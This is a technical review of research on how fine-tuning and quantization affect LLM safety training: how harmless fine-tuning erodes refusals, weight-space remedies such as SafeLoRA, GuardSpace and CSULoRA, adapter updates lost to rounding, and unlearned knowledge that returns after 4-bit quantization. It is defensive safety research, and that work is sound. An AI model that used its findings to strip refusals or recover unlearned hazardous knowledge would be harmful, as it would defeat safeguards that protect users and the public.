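Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, help explain the disagreement. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then rarer, for reasons they could not identify. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning.

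The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K's mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. The judge also mistook broken replies for harmful ones. After Qwen3-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.01% to 48.74%. But the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and many of its replies were single letters that the judge marked as unsafe.

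Taken together, these results show that refusals can wear away under harmless training, but they don't support a typical figure for the loss.

### Is LoRA the cause?

Full fine-tuning also wears down safety training. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task. Four kinds of attack then succeeded 53.84% of the time on average. Freezing the 10% of weights that mattered most for safety lowered this to 33.95%, and freezing half of all the weights lowered it to 18.43%. The safety behaviour therefore seems to be spread over many weights.

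It is less clear whether LoRA damages safety training less than full fine-tuning does. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning erases more of what a model learned earlier. Its evidence concerns backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger phrase, but the same tendency would help refusals survive LoRA. However, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) compared the two methods directly on Llama-3.1-8B and found more loss of safety with LoRA.

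Learning rates complicate any such comparison. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and high rates caused the damage in *DataRx*. A fair test would train both to the same task accuracy and then compare refusals. Rank seems to matter less. In four comparisons in *SaLoRA* (2025), increasing the rank from 16 to 32 raised the share of harmful answers once and lowered it three times.

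This is consistent with the finding that LoRA is a good way to add refusals. In the experiments behind that finding, the adapter learned from examples of refusing. An adapter trained on arithmetic sees no such examples, so its loss does not rise when the model stops refusing.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for why the refusal would disappear. They found that the gradients for safety examples lay in a few directions, while those for task examples covered many more, and the two often partly opposed each other. Each training step on the task can therefore make the model slightly less likely to refuse, and these changes add up.

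### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add some refusals to the task data, but the choice of examples matters. In *DataRx*, adding one randomly chosen safety example from the Aegis dataset per hundred task examples cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 20.24% to 7.50%. Adding the same amount from BeaverTails raised it to 59.23%, probably because that dataset is noisier.

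Zhang, Zhou and colleagues got better results, 4.31% with Aegis and 13.70% with BeaverTails, by choosing examples where the model's own answer was furthest from a refusal. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two percentage points, but safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests.

Someone who downloads a finished adapter can't use this remedy without the training data. Other methods therefore work on the weights.

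### Projecting the update

A projection splits an update into two parts, one inside a chosen set of directions and one outside, and discards one of the parts. SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, applies this to a finished adapter:

1. For each layer, subtract the weights of the base model from those of its aligned version. The difference, V, shows how alignment changed the layer.
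2. Project the adapter's update onto the directions in V.
3. If the projected update differs too much from the original update, use the projected one. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues intervene during training instead. Their method, SPF, estimates the main safety directions from as little as one example and removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with them. For example, if a step of (1, 0) would strengthen refusals and the task gradient alone would produce a step of (−2, 3), SPF removes the −2, which works against safety, and takes the step (0, 3).

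SafeLoRA confines the new update to directions that alignment used, whereas SPF keeps the update from disturbing those directions. SafeLoRA can still work, perhaps partly because V contains everything the model learned between the base and aligned versions, including how to follow instructions.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested how SafeLoRA affects task accuracy and harmful answers. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the percentage of harmful answers. They trained with several settings, so the last two columns show the most accurate SafeLoRA model and the safest one.

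| Model and task | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.94 / 5.11 | 68.46 / 6.93 | 67.78 / 3.18 | 49.73 / 2.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.07 / 5.11 | 74.07 / 3.62 | 69.93 / 6.72 | 67.73 / 3.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 44.43 / 6.80 | 76.80 / 7.03 | 81.58 / 5.86 | 70.96 / 5.11 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.73 / 6.80 | 77.73 / 5.71 | 75.93 / 9.74 | 67.80 / 6.57 |

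A safety score alone doesn't show how much accuracy a model has lost. On GSM8K, the safest Llama model lost most of the accuracy it had gained from fine-tuning, while the most accurate one lost almost none and was still safer than plain LoRA. On the science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen both less safe and less accurate.

### Training in a null space

The null space of a set of inputs consists of the directions in which those inputs have no component. A weight change that responds only to these directions leaves the layer's output for those inputs unchanged. GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses this property during training.

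It first runs several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and collects each layer's inputs in a matrix X. From XXᵀ it finds the directions that the prompts don't use, and builds a projector P with PX = 0. During training, the layer computes with W′ + BAP instead of W′ + BA, where W′ is the frozen part of the weights. For the collected prompts,

(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

whatever values A and B take. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that contribute least on harmful prompts.

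The equation covers only the prompts in X. It helps with other harmful requests to the extent that they produce similar inputs, so the prompts in X need to be varied. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers to new harmful requests were still unsafe. With more than 220, the figure fell to between 4% and 6%.

Those tests mixed 10% harmful examples into the training data, a much harsher condition than ordinary fine-tuning. After plain LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, 56.0% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers were harmful and its task accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 3.6% and 28.0% with GuardSpace. Without GuardSpace's projector, harmful answers rose to 52.0%, so the projector accounts for most of the reduction.

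When the fine-tuning data was all harmless, LoRA weakened safety much less. The original model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% after plain LoRA and 2.8% with GuardSpace. Task accuracy was 24.6% with LoRA and 26.0% with GuardSpace. SafeLoRA had the same harmful-answer rate and task accuracy as plain LoRA.

### The nearest safe update

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects a finished adapter by shrinking suspect parts instead of deleting them. Like SafeLoRA, it uses V, the difference between the aligned and base weights, as a guide to safety. It finds V's main input and output directions, then divides the adapter's update into four blocks according to whether each part uses these input directions, these output directions, both or neither.

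The block that uses both stays as it is. The method multiplies every other block b by

γ_b = 1 / (1 + λ_b), with λ_b = E_b / (E_both + 0.05 · E_total)

E_b is the block's energy, the sum of its squared entries. E_both is the energy of the block that stays, and E_total is the energy of the whole update. This rule exactly solves a minimization problem that penalizes both departures from the original update and energy outside the aligned block.

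For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where the first input and the first output are the aligned ones. The adapter's update is

| | Aligned input | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned output** | 3 | 1 |
| **Other output** | 2 | 4 |

The energies are 9, 1, 4 and 16, which add up to 30, so the denominator of λ is 9 + 0.05 × 30 = 10.5. For the entry 4, λ = 16/10.5 = 1.52 and γ = 0.40, so it shrinks to 1.58. The entry 2 has γ = 0.72 and becomes 1.45, and the entry 1 has γ = 0.91 and becomes 0.91. The entry 3 doesn't change. Keeping only the fully aligned block would set the other three entries to zero. In a real model, a last step finds the closest update with the adapter's original rank.

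The rule depends only on where an entry lies and how large its block is, so the result is the same whether the 4 was weakening refusals or helping with the new task.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that harmless data eroded safety inconsistently, so they made 5% of their training examples unsafe. The table gives attack success and scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. RESTA is an earlier method that adds a "safety vector" to the model's weights.

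| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, IFEval | Gemma-3-4B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.57 | 2.69 | 76.50 | 2.50 |
| LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58 | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| SafeLoRA | 80.89 | 62.12 | 85.06 | 4.04 |
| RESTA | 66.47 | 5.19 | 63.57 | 6.54 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 | 85.78 | 1.35 |

RESTA made both models fairly safe but worse at the task than before any fine-tuning. CSULoRA kept about 60% of Llama's gain on the task and all of Gemma's. The attack figures come from a search for typical refusal phrases, so they don't measure how harmful the remaining answers were.

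### Learned weight translation

Arazzi and colleagues reran CSULoRA on aligned models with adapters from eight professional domains, such as medicine and law. It reduced average attack success only from 54.14% to 43.63%. They think this is because different domains need different corrections. To test this, they trained pairs of adapters on the same domain data, with and without added safety examples, and measured the difference in weights within each pair. These differences were almost at right angles across domains, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, which suggests that one fixed set of safety directions would suit few adapters.

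Their alternative, NeWTral, learns the correction from such pairs. A neural network, called a translator, receives the matrices of the adapter trained without safety examples and learns to output those of the safer adapter in the pair. NeWTral uses two translators, one that stays close to the original adapter and one that changes it more. A third network sets how to blend their outputs for each matrix, using simple statistics such as the mean and size of the matrix's entries. Once trained, NeWTral can process a downloaded adapter without any training data, but each base model needs its own version.

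Across seven models with up to 72 billion weights, NeWTral cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on domain questions fell by 3.7 percentage points, close to the 2.8-point drop for adapters trained with safety examples from the start. Used alone, the aggressive translator lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 43.3 points, largely because the model began refusing ordinary questions.

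These seven models had no refusal training, so the 70% does not measure lost safety. NeWTral gives an adapter the refusals it could have learned during training. NeWTral has yet to be tested on restoring refusals that fine-tuning has eroded in an aligned model.

### When the base is already quantized

QLoRA trains an adapter on a frozen 4-bit model, so safety could weaken both when quantization rounds the aligned model's weights and when the adapter learns its task. The adapter may partly compensate for rounding errors, but task data without harmful requests provide little training signal for restoring refusals that rounding has weakened.

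An experiment could separate the two effects by fine-tuning a 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy on the same harmless data, then measuring refusals and task accuracy before and after. The studies above do not make this comparison. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for instance, trained in BF16, so their results cannot show what a 4-bit base would change.

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, warns that 4-bit QLoRA can substantially weaken safety and proposes projecting the adapters back towards safety directions. In the summary, Le treats QLoRA as a form of quantization, so it does not show how much of the damage comes from rounding and how much from fine-tuning.

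*Q-resafe* (2025) reports QLoRA results for 4-bit and 8-bit base models, and bit width made little difference. In six comparisons, attack success rates ranged from 59% to 96% and were 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points higher with the 4-bit base. Task scores were similar, apart from one drop from 62.50 to 59.13 at 4 bits. However, these runs appear to have used deliberately harmful training examples, which can overwhelm any smaller effect of rounding. They are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company fine-tunes a 4-bit model on its own harmless documents.

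Researchers have also designed ways to repair safety training in quantized models, and *Q-realign* (2026) builds one into the quantization step. It is still unknown how much ordinary QLoRA fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training.

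## Does a small behavioural update survive rounding?

Fine-tuning often changes a weight by much less than the rounding step of the format that will later store it. Whether rounding erases these small changes depends on where the weights were before fine-tuning. The changes disappear if the weights already lay exactly on values that the format can store, but if the weights lay anywhere between those values, the rounded model keeps the whole update on average, with some noise.

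For both situations, the derivations below use a rounding step of Δ = 0.01, as in the earlier 4-bit example, and assume that fine-tuning changes every weight by δ = 0.0002, which is 2% of a step.

### Base weights on the grid

Suppose that a base weight is an exact multiple of the step, w = kΔ for some whole number k. Fine-tuning moves it to w + δ. Rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ gives kΔ again whenever

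|δ| < Δ/2

Here the threshold is 0.005, which is 25 times the size of the update. A base weight of 0.05 becomes 0.0502 after fine-tuning and rounds back to 0.05. The same happens to every other weight, so the rounded model is identical to the base model.

Rounding enlarges changes just above the threshold, so a change of 0.006 moves the weight by a whole step of 0.01. When the changes in a matrix vary in size, rounding deletes the small ones and distorts the large ones, so the rounded update points in a different direction from the trained one.

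### Base weights between grid points

More generally, the base weight can lie anywhere relative to the grid. The values that round to the same grid point form a cell of width Δ, with boundaries halfway to the neighbouring grid points. The rounded base model and the rounded fine-tuned model therefore differ only in the weights that fine-tuning moves across a boundary.

For an increase of 0.0002, this happens when the weight starts less than 0.0002 below a boundary. The cell is 0.01 wide, so if every position in it is equally likely, the probability is 0.0002/0.01, or 2%. For any change smaller than a step,

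P(jump) = |δ|/Δ

Each jump has size Δ, so the average change is (|δ|/Δ) × Δ = |δ|, in the same direction as δ. For example, with a rounding step of 0.01, fine-tuning that raises a weight from 0.0549 to 0.0551 changes its rounded value from 0.05 to 0.06. A weight that rises from 0.0523 to 0.0525 still rounds to 0.05. Among 10,000 weights that should each rise by 0.0002, about 200 jump by 0.01 and the rest keep the same rounded value. The total change is about 2, as intended.

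The price is noise. The change in a single weight has a variance of |δ|Δ − δ², which gives a standard deviation of 0.0014, seven times the update itself. The cosine similarity between the intended and actual changes, over n weights, is about

nδ² / (√n |δ| × √(n|δ|Δ)) = √(|δ|/Δ) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

An update can still work with a cosine of 0.14, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each output of a layer adds up thousands of products, and the intended changes accumulate faster than the noise. If an output sums 4,096 inputs of size 1, with signs that make all the intended changes add up, the intended change in the output is 4,096 × 0.0002 = 0.82, while the noise has a standard deviation of √4,096 × 0.0014 = 0.09. The update then works almost as trained. On inputs that the update was not meant to affect, only the noise remains.

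Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, derive the same probability for quantization-aware training, where each training step may carry a weight into the next cell. They checked the assumption about positions on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and found that weights were spread almost uniformly within cells at 3, 4 and 8 bits. At 2 bits, their grid has only three values, and most weights in the middle cell sit near zero, far from a boundary. Fewer small changes therefore cross one than the formula predicts. They also point out that a smaller update makes jumps between cells rarer but not smaller.

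The derivation also assumes that both models use the same grid. When the scale comes from the largest weight in a group, fine-tuning that weight shifts the group's whole grid slightly, which adds some jumps unrelated to the update.

### Which situation applies to a release

Going from a 16-bit base model to a fine-tuned 4-bit build usually means rounding the weights twice. The base weights are already BF16 numbers, so small changes can disappear when the merged adapter is saved in BF16. Quantizing the merged model to 4 bits then rounds the weights to a new, much coarser grid. Before rounding, the weights can fall anywhere between this grid's values, so the update should survive this step on average.

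BF16 values are close enough together for many updates to survive rounding. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.0002 survives the merge. Updates are more likely to be lost when a developer releases the base model itself in FP8 or a 4-bit format, where neighbouring values are much further apart. If someone fine-tunes that model and writes the result back onto the same grid, a change must be at least half that gap to survive.

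### Merging a small adapter into a 120-billion-weight model

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this loss on NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5. They work at Abacus.AI, which released the fine-tuned models, so they were evaluating their own company's product. They wanted a small update that would correct mistakes in long coding tasks, such as repeating a step that has already failed, without disturbing the model's reasoning.

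The table compares two merges of the same rank-32 adapter, one into the BF16 release of the model and one into a release that mixes BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. It shows the norm of the change after merging as a share of the norm of the trained update. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Mamba layers are an alternative to attention for carrying information along a text. The shared experts are blocks that process every token.

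| Adapted part | Norm kept in the BF16 release | Norm kept in the mixed release |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 12% (stored in FP8) |
| Mamba input layers | 32% | 8% (stored in FP8) |
| Shared experts | 37% | 0% (stored in NVFP4) |
| All adapted weights | 34% | 7% |

The median change to a weight was only 1.5% of a BF16 rounding step. A weight that starts at a BF16 value must change by at least half a step to round to a different value, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights did. A third of the update's norm survived because these were the largest changes, which contribute most to a sum of squares. The surviving update had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the trained update.

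None of the 4-bit weights in the shared experts changed value after rounding. The 99.9th-percentile update to these weights was only 0.7% of half a quantization step. Raising the learning rate about 140-fold would change only an estimated 0.1% of them.

Larger updates kept more of their norm. The BF16 merge kept 7% of the norm after 5 training steps, 34% after 100 and 38% at the end of training. Sandha and colleagues did not want to enlarge the update to reduce this loss, because checkpoints further from the base solved fewer tasks than the one they released.

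Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with other models in *Scale-QLoRA*. They merged adapters into models that had been released in NVFP4 or MXFP4. Simple merging removed what the adapters had learned and lowered scores by up to 39 percentage points. The base model's weights were already values the format can store, so rounding the merged weights to the nearest storable values gave back the base model.

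### Training through the rounded weights

Sandha and colleagues call their remedy merge-aware fine-tuning. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add the adapter's update to the base weights at high precision.
2. Round the sum to the release format, keeping the scales that NVIDIA chose.
3. Run the model with these rounded weights and compute the loss.
4. Compute the adapter's gradient with the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding, and update the adapter's two matrices, which stay in 32 bits.

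Small changes accumulate in the adapter, as they do in the master copy in quantization-aware training. Once they add up to half a rounding step, the stored weight jumps, and the loss then reflects that jump.

Merge-aware training and ordinary LoRA on the same data both kept 34% of the update's norm after rounding, with the same cosine. But merge-aware training optimizes the exact weights in the release, while ordinary training optimizes the weights before they are rounded. Merge-aware training can therefore find an update whose surviving part produces the intended behaviour.

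The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original, NVIDIA's figures | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Original, Abacus.AI's runs | 63.3 | not run |
| Ordinary LoRA, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Merge-aware LoRA | 69.1 | 72.3 |

The headline gain on Terminal-Bench is 8.4 points, from 60.7 to 69.1. Against the original model under Abacus.AI's own test conditions, the gain is 5.8 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary LoRA.

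The comparison is good evidence for the full method but weaker evidence about rounding alone. The merge-aware run also simulated the arithmetic of the serving software, which rounds some attention values to FP8, and the ordinary run did not. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out this simulation removed more than half of an adapter's gain. The comparison also lacks a score for the ordinary adapter before merging, so it doesn't directly show that merging destroyed a gain. Sandha and colleagues chose the released checkpoint after testing four checkpoints on part of Terminal-Bench, then used the same training step for ordinary LoRA without a separate search.

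The ordinary merge also preserved some of the behavioural change. On 58 tasks, another language model judged that the original model repeated failed steps in 45.4% of its attempts, compared with 37.6% for the merged ordinary adapter and 36.8% for the merge-aware one. But the ordinary adapter declared unfinished tasks complete about as often as the original model.

Coarser formats are harder to update even with this method. In a first attempt on the mixed release, which used one learning rate for all formats, the adapter kept growing, but every 4-bit weight in the served model was unchanged after 105 steps. For the final version, Sandha and colleagues left the 4-bit experts unchanged, used a fourfold learning rate for the FP8 layers and adapted some BF16 layers instead. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 62.8 to 64.0.

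Li and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by training only the block scales and leaving every 4-bit code unchanged. Merging loses nothing because the trained scales are already in the storage format. Across four models and four tasks, both this method and training through the rounded weights preserved the adapter's accuracy.

### An FP8 copy that lost its style

A quantizer can also remove an update by being too accurate. In *DAQ*, a Tencent report, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on dialogues in a distinctive style. They made several FP8 copies and scored each from 0 to 2 on how well it kept the style, and separately on general ability.

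| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, BF16 | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| FP8, default scales | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, scales with the smallest error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, scales that best preserve the update's signs | 1.761 | 1.438 |

The default scales come from each block's largest weight. For the next row, the software tried scales around the default and kept those with the smallest squared rounding error. The resulting copy was closer to the fine-tuned weights than the default FP8 copy was, yet it lost almost all of the trained style. Versions of AWQ and SmoothQuant, which both take activations into account, scored 1.399 and 1.378.

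Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a base weight of 5.0 that fine-tuning raises to 5.3. Rounding to 5 gives a squared error of 0.09 and deletes the change, while rounding to 6 gives 0.49 and keeps a change in the right direction. An error-minimizing method therefore picks 5. But the example depends on the base weight lying exactly on the grid. If fine-tuning had raised the weight from 5.3 to 5.6, the same method would have rounded the base weight to 5 and the fine-tuned weight to 6.

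DeepSeek-V3's base weights probably lay close to a grid, because DeepSeek released them in FP8 and Yu and colleagues converted them to BF16 before fine-tuning. This suggests, going beyond their own explanation, that the error-minimizing search recovered the base model's original grid. On that grid, the base weights have almost no rounding error, so the only remaining error comes from deleting the small update. A different scale would add rounding errors to nearly every weight. The default scales may have preserved some style because they were slightly off the original grid.

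This is an inference, but two details support it. The style score fell from 0.516 to 0.322 and then 0.260 as the search concentrated on scales nearer the default. It fell less, to between 0.440 and 0.642, when each channel had a single scale, an arrangement that fits DeepSeek's block-wise grid less well. The search cannot have fully recovered the old grid, because the rounded model's difference from the base still had a cosine of 0.235 with the trained update. Comparing the chosen scales with those in DeepSeek's original files would test the explanation.

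As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose delta-aware quantization, which subtracts the base weights from the quantized weights and compares the result with the trained update. One version searches for the quantization that maximizes the share of weights that changed in the same direction as in the trained update, and another maximizes the cosine similarity between the two changes. Their best style scores were 1.761 and 1.726, respectively. Both are slightly above the unquantized model's 1.709, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

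The remedy raised the rounding error without clearly harming general ability. So far it has been tested only on one model, with one toy dataset, in FP8. If the old-grid explanation is right, much of the benefit may come from moving the base weights off that grid, and a model originally released in BF16 would gain less.

### Percentages that measure different things

Sandha and colleagues report a norm of 34% after a BF16 merge. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, find that two 4-bit quantizers keep over 99% of an update's projection. These figures measure different things, a norm and a projection, so they don't show that 4-bit rounding preserves an update better than BF16 does.

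Let d be the intended update and d′ the change after rounding. The three common measures are

norm kept = ‖d′‖ / ‖d‖

cosine = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

projection = d·d′ / ‖d‖² = norm kept × cosine

The norm counts noise as if it were part of the update, so it can exceed 1. Noise lowers the cosine. The projection measures only how far the weights moved in the intended direction, and it ignores any noise at right angles to that direction. The worked example, with δ = 0.0002 and Δ = 0.01, shows how far apart the measures can be:

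| Measure | Base on the grid | Base between grid points, both models rounded | Base between grid points, only the fine-tuned model rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm kept | 0 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| Cosine | undefined | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Projection | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns describe the same quantized model and differ only in the baseline subtracted from it. Masud and Shefa subtract a base model quantized in the same way, so most of the base's rounding errors cancel out. Yu and colleagues subtract the unquantized base, which leaves all those errors in the result.

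For the BF16 merge, the projection is 0.34 × 0.26, or about 9%, which is the figure to compare with the 99%. The large remaining gap makes sense because Sandha and colleagues wrote their update back onto the base model's own grid, while Masud and Shefa rounded 16-bit models onto a new one.

Even a single measure, used consistently, can fail to predict behaviour. Yu and colleagues' error-minimizing search produced an FP8 copy with nearly the same cosine as the default copy (0.235 versus 0.239) but a much lower style score (0.260 versus 1.081). Sandha and colleagues' two merged adapters matched on norm and cosine but scored 5.6 points apart on Terminal-Bench. An update that survives on average also may not preserve the trained behaviour. Sandha and colleagues note that 4-bit rounding can undo small updates meant to make a model forget something. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than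 Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, finds that shifts in refusal depend on the specific rounding error and not just its size.

### Updates lost during BF16 training

Rounding can erase an update during training, before anyone merges or quantizes the model. Training builds the update from many small steps. If the software stores the trained weights only in BF16 and adds each step directly to them, it rounds the weights to BF16 after every step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) shows that any step smaller than 1/512 of the weight then disappears.

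Repeating the step doesn't help, because each update is rounded away separately. A thousand steps of 0.00001 should change a weight of 0.02 by 0.01, but the weight stays at 0.02. The usual protection is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, as in quantization-aware training.

Singh studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In 9 of 12 open codebases, a default or documented recipe stored trained weights in BF16 without a master copy. Singh also ran training without the copy and checked the updates every 100 steps. Rounding had erased at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights.

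For the model π0.5, the master copy raised the success rate on simulated tasks from 89.0% to 97.7% at the default learning rate. At a tenth of that rate, where the steps are smaller, it raised success from 5.1% to 80.9%. The training loss still fell in the runs that reached only 5.1%, so it did not reveal the failure. A smaller model, trained at its own default rate, gained 10.2 points from the master copy under one testing method and 4.2 under another.

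Released language models show traces of the same rounding. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that fine-tuning left 14% of the weights exactly the same in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 39% and 52% in the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo, an open model family. The two OLMo updates were less than half a percent of the size of the weights, so Abacus.AI's unusual recipe is not the only one that produces small behavioural updates. The behaviour may still survive, because the weights that did change may carry it.

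The evidence on training language models without a master copy is mixed. Singh cites an experiment where keeping a 32-bit copy raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy score from 0.143 to 0.187. In another, on a much smaller model, BF16 storage gave a lower loss on unseen text at a high learning rate but a higher loss at two lower rates. Losing small updates to rounding acts partly like lowering the learning rate, so a comparison at a single rate can mislead.

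LoRA is less vulnerable to rounding during training. Its adapter weights are small, so the gaps between neighbouring BF16 values are small too, and developers usually train them at higher learning rates. Singh estimates that almost all updates as large as the learning rate survive in the LoRA recipes examined, though smaller updates could still disappear. A small adapter may lose more to rounding later, when someone merges it into the base model.

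If there isn't enough memory for a master copy, the software can save each rounding error and add it to the next step. It can also round stochastically, so that a weight 2% of the way to the next grid point moves there with a probability of 2%. The rounded weights then match the unrounded ones on average, so small changes survive on average, with added noise. Stochastic rounding could preserve a merged adapter in the same way, but Sandha and colleagues, who did not test this, object that the result would again differ from the model used to compute the loss during training.

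## Why can quantization bring back knowledge a model was trained to forget?

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove something a model has learned, such as private information, a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making weapons. One reason to do it is that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their data. Retraining a model without the unwanted material would work by definition, but it is too expensive for a large model, so developers make a small update to the finished model instead. In several experiments, rounding the weights to 4 bits undid most of the update's effect.

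### How a model learns to forget

The developer divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. The usual loss is

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how strongly training protects the retained material.

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the ordinary training objective on the forget set, making each actual next token less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the forget set as rejected answers, and its updates get smaller once a text has become much less probable than it was in the original model.

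Neither method protects the model's other abilities, so developers add the term L_retain. One version is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Another penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's. Developers also use low learning rates, often 0.00001 or less. Both L_retain and the low learning rates keep the new weights close to the old ones.

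### The first measurements

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. The methods were GA and NPO, each used alone or with one of the two retain terms. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep related facts from a fan wiki.

Each cell below gives two scores. The first measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the original text, and the second measures how well it answers questions about the retained material.

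| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 / 66.9 | 99.0 / 65.7 | 85.3 / 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 / 74.5 | not reported | 13.6 / 62.0 |
| GA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GA + retain training | 0.0 / 44.2 | 0.8 / 43.7 | 17.9 / 51.9 |
| GA + KL penalty | 13.0 / 33.7 | 12.4 / 35.1 | 75.6 / 51.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 17.8 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 / 58.6 | 0.9 / 50.5 | 66.0 / 53.2 |
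| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 / 35.1 | 11.7 / 23.4 | 70.9 / 50.4 |

Gradient ascent (GA) without a retain term seems to resist quantization, but only because it destroyed the model. With three of the four methods that include a retain term, the model stopped reproducing the novels at 16 and 8 bits but reproduced them again at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ were no better than round-to-nearest at preventing this recovery on MUSE's other task, which uses BBC news articles.

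Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The 83% appears to use the 4-bit original model as its baseline, because in their example the gradient ascent (GA) model with a KL penalty recovers to about 89%, which matches 75.6/85.3.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to about 54% for the news articles after quantization. These figures match an average of Zhang and colleagues' recitation scores, divided by the full-precision original model's score. Dividing the 4-bit scores by the 4-bit original's score instead gives 92%, so the 54% doesn't mean that newer models recover less.

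### Two explanations

Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning changes the weights so little that most of them round to the same 4-bit values as the original model's weights. The quantized unlearned model is then nearly the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

Wang and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on a precise setting of the weights. They approximate the loss after rounding by

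L(W + E) ≈ L(W) + gᵀE + ½EᵀHE

where E is the rounding error, g is the gradient and H describes how sharply the loss curves. If unlearning ends in a sharp minimum, where H is large, even a small E raises the loss a lot. Rounding then disturbs the forgetting without having to restore the old weights.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | If both models round to the same values | If forgetting sits in a sharp minimum |
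|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | More weights change value, so more forgetting survives | The error is about a sixteenth as large, so forgetting survives |
| Larger updates | Forgetting survives wherever the changes are | Forgetting survives if training also reaches a flatter region |
| Random noise as large as the rounding error | The knowledge stays forgotten | The knowledge returns |

The 8-bit results fit both.

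### Evidence that the original model returns

The retained knowledge in the Harry Potter experiment supports the first explanation. At full precision, the four methods with a retain term scored from 33.7 to 58.6. At 4 bits, they all scored between 50.4 and 53.2, close to the 4-bit original's 50.5. Rounding therefore undid the accidental damage along with the forgetting. A random disturbance might restore knowledge of the novels, but it would be unlikely to also repair other knowledge.

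*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much a model's weights changed during GA with retain training on the news articles. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. After rounding, 99.0% of the weights had the same value before and after unlearning at 8 bits, and 99.94% did at 4 bits.

But if 99% of the weights already match at 8 bits, where the knowledge stays forgotten, the share of matching weights can't fully explain why the knowledge returns. The remaining 1% can apparently be enough to keep it forgotten. The comparison is rough because Mishra and Mehreen spaced their grid evenly over each matrix's full range, and fewer weights would match with the usual small groups.

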